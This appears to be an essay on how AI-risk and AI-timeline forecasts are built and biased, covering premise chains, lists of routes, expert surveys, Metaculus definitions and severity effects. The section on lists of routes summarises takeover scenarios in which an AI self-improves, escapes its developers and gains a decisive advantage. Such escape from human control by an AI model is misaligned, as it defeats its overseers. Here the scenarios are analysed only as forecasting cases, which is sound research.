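In the previous section's coin-toss example, all six premises have either a 95% or a 65% chance, depending on the toss. The first premise has an 80% chance. If it holds, the coin probably fell the favourable way, so the second has an 83% chance. The remaining four have chances of 85%, 88%, 90% and 91%, each assuming that all the earlier premises hold. Someone who answers 80% for every premise gets a 26% chance that all six hold, instead of the correct 41%.

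Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky chose because it went wrong, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable in 2015. If 2% was the right total and the last two stages together deserved 75%, the chance of passing the first four was under 3%, not the 6% implied by Silver's figures. A probability that is too low for a late stage therefore doesn't show that the total is too low, because the probability for an earlier stage may be too high.

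Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith's report. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to choose middling probabilities. If they give each step about 50%, the product is about 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the format. Soares's own probabilities multiplied to 77% with three steps (85%, 95% and 95%), but quick answers to all six premises multiplied to 69%.

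Carlsmith anticipates the problem and includes a three-premise version in his report, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises.

The report also includes a version phrased in terms of survival, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares replies that this changes the wording but not the structure, because humanity still survives if any one of the premises fails. Answering 50% on all six premises would therefore give a survival probability of 63 in 64. Soares thinks a real test would make survival the outcome that needs several things to go right. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent,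 safety-conscious research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance.

Both chains leave something out. The full formula is

P(outcome) = P(all steps hold) + P(some step fails) × P(outcome anyway, if some step fails)

and multiplying the steps gives only the first term. For catastrophe, "anyway" covers cases such as researchers building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound for this reason, but doubts that such cases make up as much as half of the risk. If that is right, the full figure is less than twice the product.

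The missing term could be much larger for survival. Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture. If the chance of surviving when the chain's conditions are not all met were 50%, the overall chance of survival in Soares's illustration would rise from 22.5% to 61%. For the overall chance to reach 95%, that conditional chance would have to be about 94%. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely humanity is to survive under unfavourable conditions, which reversing the chain does not establish.

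### In defence of counting the steps

Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) after Yudkowsky called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He replied that his figures were conditional and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen every earlier stage succeed, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

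Kaufman argues that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also says that businesses predict sales much better by estimating what share of customers will get through each stage of a purchase and multiplying those estimates than by guessing the final figure. But a business can usually measure each stage on past customers, while nobody has measured how often a trillion dollars of AI damage leads to human disempowerment.

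People who judge a whole story at once, instead of step by step, can make the opposite mistake. As the experiments in the previous section showed, adding a plausible cause can make an event seem more likely, even though it adds a requirement. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of its conclusion, may hide how many things have to happen. He also feels that the catastrophe he describes is "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

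In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says that some arguments do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It would be a mistake to shorten that chain just because long chains produce small probabilities. If one factor affects several premises, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise. For instance, a forecaster could estimate the chance that AI capabilities will rise very quickly, then estimate the later steps separately for a fast and a slow rise.

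### Lists of routes

Writers who think that chains understate the risk often present disaster as a disjunctive event instead, with several routes to it. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

- Someone discovers how to run general AI on computing power that is already plentiful, so that huge numbers of AIs can run at once.
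- AI designs faster hardware for itself, over and over.
- AI designs smarter AI, over and over.
- People gradually hand control to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply.

Blocking one route would not be enough to keep humans in control, and Sotala notes that the routes can reinforce one another. For example, plentiful computing power could speed up hardware design, which could help AI design smarter AI.

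Adding the routes' probabilities would therefore count some futures more than once. If each of the four routes has a 10% chance, the sum is 40%. But if the three fast routes always happen together and the gradual one is independent of them, the chance of at least one is 19%.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that measures against one danger can also make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted organisations, for example, may reduce misuse but can also concentrate power. If preventing one disaster makes another more likely, the two are less likely to happen together, and the chance of at least one moves closer to the sum of their separate chances. An argument that lists many routes has to show which of them share causes and which trade off, because the number of routes alone does not determine the overall risk.

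The routes may also all depend on an earlier condition. Sotala's four routes to an advantage mostly concern Carlsmith's disempowerment step. If Carlsmith's figures for the first four premises are right, the chance of reaching that step is 13.5%. Even if some route to disempowerment were then certain, the probability of catastrophe would be at most 12.8%. A higher estimate would require different numbers earlier in the chain, or catastrophes that bypass it.

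Each route can itself be a conjunction. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) agrees with critics who object to a single story with many burdensome details, and offers a table of alternatives. Each complete scenario combines one choice from each of five categories. In "the classic takeover", a single AI makes itself far more intelligent, escapes from its developers, waits until it is very capable and then gains a decisive advantage. The table helps forecasters avoid overlooking a route, but each scenario built from it is still the kind of detailed story the critics object to.

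Some of Sotala's scenarios also fall outside the event Carlsmith forecasts. Sotala counts a disaster as catastrophic if it seriously harms human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people. In one scenario, weak AIs rebel early, do catastrophic damage and are then contained. That would meet Sotala's definition, but it would not count in Carlsmith's forecast because humanity would not be permanently disempowered. Adding it to the list broadens the question and lowers the minimum stakes.

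Long lists of routes have their own version of the multiple-stage problem. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, out of reluctance to go lower, would arrive at 65%. Soares, posting as So8res, gives more than 90% to disaster from artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argues that most possible outcomes are disastrous and that survival requires a narrow course. His argument depends on how probable the outcomes are as well as how many there are, since many improbable disasters can still have a small total probability.

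### When splitting a question improves accuracy

Most experiments on splitting questions have used quantities whose true values researchers can look up. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Splitting improved the estimates on five of the six problems whose answers were in the millions or billions. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct estimates were off by an average factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for estimates built from parts.

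Splitting, however, made the average error larger on three of the four problems whose answers were 4,004 or less. For the number of Argentines who immigrate to the United States each year, the average error rose from a factor of about 5 to a factor of 47. People disagreed as much about each part of that problem as about the whole, so splitting it did not make the task easier.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting an estimate into parts when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, but the parts may not be much easier. To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, forecasters have to imagine a world in which four uncertain things have already happened. Their errors may also be in the same direction if general optimism or pessimism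 affects every answer. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but if all six estimates are a fifth too low, their product is only 26% of what it should be.

A different kind of split has support from research on probabilities. In the two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They gave some answers directly and built others from conditional probabilities involving a related event. The second method was more accurate and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. To use it for event A, a forecaster picks a related event B and calculates

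P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

This is a weighted average, so random errors tend to shrink, and it includes the futures in which B does not happen. A chain of premises has neither advantage. The experiments therefore give more support to estimating risk separately for different scenarios, for example fast and slow AI progress, than to multiplying the probabilities of six premises.

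There is little direct evidence about chains of premises. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 research review that found few comparisons of split forecasts with forecasts made as a whole, and notes that the methods tested were quite unlike multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no question. The post suggests that four forecasters working in parallel could provide such evidence in under six hours by making 70 forecasts and choosing at random whether to split each one. One commenter adds that people who split a question tend to think about it for longer, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of splitting from that of extra effort.

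## AI milestones that sound alike and get dates decades apart

Carlsmith's reviewers gave different answers to the same questions, but the answers of groups with similar views can differ just as widely when their questions only sound alike. In October 2023, a survey asked one random group of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every human task, and another group when machines would be able to do every human job. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs.

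### How the survey worked

The survey belongs to a series that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the 2023 results in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. They looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and heard back from 2,778, or 15% of the working addresses. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. (Later questions did cover the risk of human extinction.)

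Each person saw one of two versions of a question, chosen at random. One was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

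The survey also randomly assigned each person one of two answer formats, which they used throughout. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, people said how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* format, they gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. (The 40 was a mistake in an earlier edition, which the researchers kept for consistency.)

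Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%, which can be far from the typical respondent's own 50% date. If 45% of respondents were sure that a milestone would arrive by 2040 and the rest were sure that it would arrive after 2150, the published date would be later than 2150.

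Something like this happened with FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The gap between HLMI and FAOL therefore depends heavily on which probability level is compared. The pooled chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, and that of FAOL ten years later, in 2037. At 50%, the gap was 69 years. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the same method, the pooled chance reached 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL.

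The FAOL date also depends partly on the curve-fitting. Respondents given the fixed-years format gave no estimates for any year after 2073, so their later probabilities come from the shape of the fitted gamma curve. The date is also unstable, moving 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Within the 2023 sample, people who had published at the two venues from the earlier survey differed from the others by about six years on FAOL and about three months on HLMI.

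None of this makes the gap an artefact of pooling. It was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, and it is plain in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. These are the medians that Adamczewski reports for 2023:

| | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
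| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance at the longest horizon offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

### Why jobs get later dates than tasks

A job seems to be a collection of tasks, or one large task. If so, machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation of labor cannot arrive after high-level machine intelligence. The pooled answers place it later, which would then be an impossible order, like that of the Istanbul analysts' averages. Each respondent could still have been consistent, because each dated only one of the two milestones.

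Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and do not know the cause. They write that, to the extent that the two definitions describe the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by wording or format alone. This does not explain which part of the wording matters, and respondents may not have taken the definitions to describe the same event.

Respondents were randomly assigned to the HLMI or FAOL group, so the gap is very unlikely to reflect a difference in expertise or temperament. The answer format cannot be the cause either, since the table shows a large gap in both formats.

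The two questions differed in more than their definitions, however. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the HLMI group was to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group had no such instruction, so a researcher who expected a war or a collapse of research funding could reasonably have given FAOL a later date. But how likely would the disruption have to be? If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

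P(FAOL within 10 years) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI within 10 years, given no disruption)

The average answers in Adamczewski's tables were 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI, so the chance of no disruption could be at most about a third. AI researchers would have had to think there was at least about a two-in-three chance that something would badly disrupt science by 2033. A few may have thought so, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole gap.

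Another difference is the questions that came first. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last to go and dated that as well. Someone who has just said the hardest job will take 80 years can hardly say all jobs will take 30. In support theory's terms, the earlier questions unpack the ways in which "every job" could fail to be true. People asked about "every task" without first being asked about surgeons may not have thought of surgery at all.

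This probably contributes, but it cannot be the full explanation either. The pooled dates for two single jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, were later than the date for HLMI, and respondents gave those dates before they reached the question about full automation. So thinking about one demanding job was enough to make people forecast a later date than others gave for all tasks together. The date for one of the survey's narrower tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was also later than HLMI's. That comparison is less direct, because HLMI is about doing better than human workers, and nobody knew in 2023 whether any human could solve those problems.

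Respondents may understand "task" and "occupation" differently. The survey offers some evidence against one version of this explanation, in which tasks suggest mental work, occupations include manual work, and the gap between their dates reflects how far robotics lags behind. AI researchers work mostly at computers, yet their job got a later date than surgery. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, their answers fell most often under computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), ahead of healthcare (56) and management (49).

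A better version is that a task sounds narrow and well specified, while a job includes deciding what needs doing, dealing with vague demands and taking responsibility for failures. Machines could then do every "task" decades before they could replace a manager. Both forecasts could be sound, and the reader would be wrong to assume that they concern the same event. Alternatively, respondents may have forecast adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instruction, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy. They would then be predicting that people will keep working for decades in jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply.

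The survey design can't show which of these explanations is right, because the definition, the clause about disruption and the jobs asked about beforehand all changed together. Varying them independently would take eight versions of the question. The 2,488 answers from 2023 would have given about 310 per version, more than the 202 used for the whole FAOL forecast in 2022. A simpler check would be to ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference in their answers. The existing data might show whether examples matter, because each respondent also gave dates for four randomly assigned tasks from a list of 39 narrower ones. If people who were assigned hard tasks gave later dates for HLMI, their idea of "every task" must have come partly from the examples.

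Another result supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in most research areas is not the same as reaching it in every task, and Grace and colleagues call the estimate very rough.

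Adamczewski finds that publications report the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, so most readers have not had to choose between them. He proposes a single estimate that combines both questions and uses the median instead of the mean. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A combined estimate makes it harder to pick the convenient date, and the range is more informative than any single year. But combining the questions makes sense only if they measure the same event. If respondents thought they were about different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement.

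### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two answer formats are a much clearer example of a framing effect, because the event is worded identically in both. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

A consistent forecaster would give the same curve in either format. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years must give it at least a 50% chance within 20 years. But the median answer from people asked about 20 years was 30%. The pattern is just as strong for retail salespeople. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043, which is later than about 85% of the answers in the other format.

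This effect has appeared in every edition of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023), with the fixed-years format giving later dates. Because respondents were assigned a format at random, the difference must come from how people turn their beliefs into numbers. The answers given in one format therefore don't match what similar people would say in the other, and the survey doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

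The headline date of 2047 combines answers from the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats, between which the 2023 survey divided the HLMI respondents almost evenly. If all of them had answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the published date would have been about 2040. In the fixed-years format, it would have been about 2057. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 editions, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The movement is more trustworthy than either date because both editions used both formats. Even the fixed-years format put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

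Nobody has established why the formats differ. Partition dependence, the pull towards an even split, does not fit, because it would raise the low probabilities that people give for the near future, whereas the fixed-years format lowers them. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent expected the chance of HLMI to reach 10% after five years, but in the fixed-years format the median probability for ten years was also 10%. A simpler guess is that people hesitate to name a distant year, which would make fixed-probabilities forecasts earlier, and hesitate to state a high probability, which would make fixed-years forecasts later.

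A later edition of the survey, carried out in 2024, could help. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. *FAQ* also lists inconsistency across wordings among the most serious limitations of the series. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but this finding gives no new date for either milestone.

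### Metaculus's two definitions of general AI

Metaculus avoids words such as "every task" and defines general AI through tests. For its "weakly general" question, one system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
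- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about "general" AI has a different list:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can also send images and audio;
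- control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people;
- answer 90% of the questions correctly on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional fields;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A system could meet the stronger definition without meeting the weaker one. It might build the car and pass the exams but fail at *Montezuma's Revenge*, or have trained on too many SAT papers to qualify. Forecasters expect weakly general AI first because they think its tests are easier, not because the definitions require that order.

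Each list requires a single system to pass every test, so its date is the date on which that system passes the last one. For general AI, the robot test is the most likely to be last, as 80,000 Hours' remark about robotics suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that by some year each of the other three tests has a 95% chance of having been passed and the robot test has a 55% chance, all independent. The chance that all four have been passed is 47%. Dropping the robot test would raise it to 86%, while dropping any one of the others would raise it only to 50%. A reader interested in AI that can do office work would therefore be using a forecast that depends mostly on whether a robot can assemble a model car. The researchers in the 2023 survey were fairly hopeful about a similar task, with a pooled forecast of at least a 50% chance that within ten years a robot with non-specialised hardware could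 build any LEGO set from its instructions.

The weakly general question was still open when Metaculus showed its median of September 2027, and whether existing AI already qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the criteria. AI that proves famous conjectures can certainly reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section. But the training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be difficult to show because developers train their models on enormous quantities of text from the web. Somebody also has to stage a suitable Turing test, and companies usually train chatbots to admit that they are AI. A lenient reader could treat these requirements as formalities and call the milestone reached, but on a strict reading it could remain unmet for years for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

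Some forecasters may answer a question's title rather than its criteria. Metaculus scores people on how the question resolves, so they have a reason to read the rules, whereas the researchers in the AI Impacts survey received $50 whatever they answered. The survey's date for machines being able to do every task came before its date for the single job of AI researcher, which suggests that at least some respondents were dating a general impression of "high-level machine intelligence" rather than its definition.

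It is harder to tell whether Metaculus forecasters were answering the question's title or its rules. Their median for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues, and stood at November 2030 in 2026. Forecasters could have chosen earlier dates because they answered the title and saw chatbots improve, or because they had read the rules and expected better models to speed up robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 in the spring of 2026, but its question was about AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a different and in most respects harder test.

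A separate question about the model car alone would help show whether forecasters are answering the criteria. No system can meet all four criteria before some robot has built the car, so the probability given to the car by any date should be at least as high as the probability given to general AI. If the same forecasters gave the car a lower probability, at least some of them would not be answering the criteria.

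## How the severity of an outcome affects its judged probability

If AI eliminates at least half of all jobs, it also eliminates at least a tenth of them. By the extension rule, the larger loss therefore cannot be more probable, but the rule does not determine how much less probable it is. If there is a 30% chance that AI eliminates at least a tenth of jobs, the chance that it eliminates at least half might be close to 30%, if whatever lets AI do a tenth of jobs soon lets it do the rest, or close to zero, if the remaining work is much harder to automate. Forecasters who say 25% and 1% disagree about AI and the economy, but neither is making a logical mistake. Size alone also does not determine which outcome is more probable. A loss of between 10% and 12% of jobs is smaller than a loss of at least half, but it could easily be less probable.

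Published figures rarely show how people adjust for size. Grace and colleagues compare their own 2023 survey of AI researchers with three American polls from the same year, by Gallup, YouGov and Harvard CAPS/Harris:

| Survey | Outcome in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI reduces the total number of jobs | 75% expected it |
| YouGov | Replacement of jobs | 50% were concerned |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Mass unemployment | 68% were concerned |
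| Grace and colleagues | Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | 47% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |

Grace and colleagues suggest that severity might explain part of the variation, because people consider more extreme scenarios less likely. The mildest outcome has the highest figure and the most extreme has the lowest. But mass unemployment sounds worse than "replacement of jobs" and worried more people. Gallup also asked what people expected, while the others asked about concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone might reasonably be as concerned about an outcome with a 6% chance as about one with a 60% chance that is a tenth as bad. The researchers may also have thought differently from the public. The comparison can't show whether severity changes people's estimates, let alone biases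 them.

### Same evidence, different stakes

In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn isolated the effect of severity by keeping the evidence the same and changing only the consequences. They showed participants an orchard drawn as a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Participants estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick an apple from a yellow tree if she chose an apple at random. One randomly chosen group read that the yellow trees' apples were fatally poisonous, and the other read that they were merely sour. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which the share of yellow trees was under 5%, 50% and over 90%.

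Estimates were higher for poison than for sour fruit in the first experiment (73 people after exclusions) and in two repetitions (100 and 227 people). The published statistics imply average gaps of about five, three and three percentage points. Severity accounted for only 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation between people's average estimates. For the grid with the fewest yellow trees, even people who read about sour apples estimated about 13% on average, when the true figure was under 5%. The general tendency to overestimate small probabilities therefore had a larger effect than severity.

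The effect of severity is hard to study outside the laboratory because severe events are usually also rare, and people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. In the early 1980s, Allan Murphy and colleagues found that weather forecasters overestimated the chance of severe weather. The forecasters may have been influenced by the danger, or only by the rarity of such weather.

### Unequal costs of error

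Harris, Corner and Hahn think people raise their estimates to avoid the more harmful mistake. The farmer's daughter may die if he underestimates the danger, whereas overestimating it leads only to some unnecessary precautions. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, had already used unequal consequences of this kind to explain why people's probability judgements depend on how good or bad the outcome would be.

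A simple model shows how far such costs can move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of the true chance q and reports r. Each percentage point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. The report with the lowest expected cost is the one for which

P(q ≤ r) = k / (k + 1)

Suppose a forecaster thinks q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%. The best report depends on how bad each error is, even though the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the best report is 10%. If underestimating is three times as bad as overestimating, the best report is 15%, and if it is nine times as bad, 18%. If overestimating is three times as bad, k is 1/3 and the best report is 5%.

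The shift depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about the probability. A forecaster who is certain that the probability is 10% should report 10%, however harmful an error would be. One who thinks it could be anywhere between 0% and 60% should move from 30% to 45% when underestimating is three times as harmful as overestimating. On many AI questions, forecasters' ranges are at least that wide. A raised figure can be a sensible basis for precautions, but it will mislead readers who take it for the forecaster's actual belief. If people raise their estimates without noticing, as Harris suspects, the shift is also an error of judgement.

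If people raise their estimates because underestimating a severe outcome is worse than overestimating it, severity should matter only when somebody can act on the estimate. Harris, Corner and Hahn tested this by telling everyone that the apples were poisonous. One group read that the farmer had no way left to protect his daughter. The other read that he was considering an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and wanted the estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about three points higher on average. In another experiment, people judged the chance that debris from training aircraft would fall on dry land, which was either a densely populated town or wasteland. They gave higher estimates for the town when the air force wanted the figure to choose a site, but not when it had no other site available. The difference between those two results was not statistically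 significant, so they support the explanation less than they appear to. Harris also ran two experiments, not included in the 2009 paper, about a plane that had to drop a bomb over either a city or empty fields. Nobody in the story had anything left to decide, and severity did not affect the estimates.

Later experiments reproduced the effect of severity but raised doubts about the explanation. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, found higher estimates for bad outcomes among 389 Americans who answered online about dice rolls and a falling container. They found the same among 200 people on a London campus, who considered a game in which a player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, replacing it each time. The average estimate of the chance of drawing the one red counter at least once was 45.7% when doing so meant losing £5, and 37.2% when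 nothing was at stake. The players had no decision to make, so any difference between the consequences of overestimating and underestimating should not have mattered. The correct answer was 52%, so estimates were more accurate when money was at stake. People tend to underestimate the probability that something will happen at least once, and they did so here.

A repetition of the counter game with a more careful procedure found no overall effect of severity. Harris and colleagues think the results may differ by chance. *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010) proposes another explanation for such effects, that people mistake the excitement or fear caused by high stakes for a sign that the outcome is likely. But de Molière and Harris failed to replicate that work in 2016, and their combined data favoured no effect. The severity effect has held up in several experiments but not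 all, and its cause remains uncertain. The participants were students and other members of the public, so the results do not show whether trained forecasters make the same adjustment.

### Wishful thinking

People might judge a bad outcome more likely because they fear it, or less likely because they hope to avoid it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. In an early study, children drew cards from packs in which one card in ten had a picture. Almost half the children expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one.

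Adults show a weaker version of this effect when asked to predict what will happen. Across 12 samples with 841 people, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. At that ratio, if half of people predict an outcome when they don't want it, about 69% would predict it when they want it. But across nine samples in which people judged how likely the outcome was, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

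*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments that support the biased guessing explanation of wishful thinking. When people have to choose between two answers and have little evidence for either, they choose the one they want to be true, knowing that it is a guess. A survey that asks "Will AI be good for humanity, yes or no?" is therefore more open to wishful thinking than one that asks for a probability.

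The experiments behind these averages used games of chance with known odds, which left little room for interpretation. In more natural settings, Krizan and Windschitl found a small effect of desire on judged likelihood (0.20 standard deviations, from five samples). They also suggest that people restrain their wishes when they know the outcome will show whether they were right. A forecast about AI in 2100 gives people much less reason for such restraint than a bet on a card. Massey et al. (2011) argue that experience may make people better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic, since new information also gives them new ways to justify what they want to believe.

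People tend to expect what they hope for, but this is weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it seems. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But expectations can also shape preferences, and the same information can shape both. For example, someone who has good reasons to expect AI to go well also has good reasons to like it.

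People also rate their own risk of misfortune, on average, below the average person's. Harris and colleagues show that this can happen without any bias. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew whether they would get it and compared their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3. If the 6% who would get it answered +3 and everyone else answered −1, the mean would be −0.76, which looks like optimism even though everyone answered correctly.

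More recent research does find wishful thinking about feared outcomes. Jan Engelmann, Joël van der Weele and an international team asked people to identify patterns, some of which meant a possible electric shock or loss of money. *Research Explores Why We Tend To Employ Wishful Thinking* reports that participants were worse at recognising the threatening patterns and tended to mistake them for more welcome ones. Engelmann told Neuroscience News that earlier studies had mainly looked at good outcomes, such as winning a lottery. This bias is the opposite of the one in the orchard study, but the tasks differed. The orchard participants judged a fictional danger to somebody else from a clear picture, while Engelmann and van der Weele's participants faced a real penalty and had to interpret what they saw.

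### The status quo and very large claims

Forecasters may also give dramatic outcomes low probabilities because they expect things to stay as they are. In experiments from 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people chose an option more often when it was presented as the status quo. Those experiments were about choices, though, and a person can prefer the status quo without expecting it to last. Expecting little change is often good forecasting for short deadlines, but it becomes a bias if the forecaster still expects little change out of habit over a long period or in a field that is changing unusually fast.

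Scepticism about very large effects can also be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1-in-100 chance that a new technology will matter as much as electricity and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will matter as much as agriculture. If the evidence for each claim is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probabilities rise to about 17% and 2%. The larger claim gets the lower figure entirely because of its lower starting probability. Two forecasters can disagree about that starting probability without either being biased by the stakes. Experiments like the orchard do not test this kind of disagreement, because every participant sees the true frequency.

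Past upheavals are only a limited guide to choosing a starting point, partly because they look more predictable in hindsight than they were. Yudkowsky (2008) describes an experiment in which students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and said what probability they would have given each of four outcomes. The experimenters told some groups how the conflict ended, but gave each of them a different ending. Each of these groups assigned the ending it had been told a substantially higher probability than the other groups did.

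### Scope insensitivity

People sometimes give nearly the same answer regardless of the size of what they are asked about, which psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Forecasts can show the same pattern, although the survey measured how much people cared rather than what they expected to happen.

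According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), researchers in 2012 asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary participants in a forecasting tournament gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. At a constant risk, a 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six, and a 15% chance implies 28%. The superforecasters' 24% is close to that, and a government that survives the first three months may well be safer in the next three. The ordinary forecasters' answers make sense only if the government faced almost no risk in the second three months.

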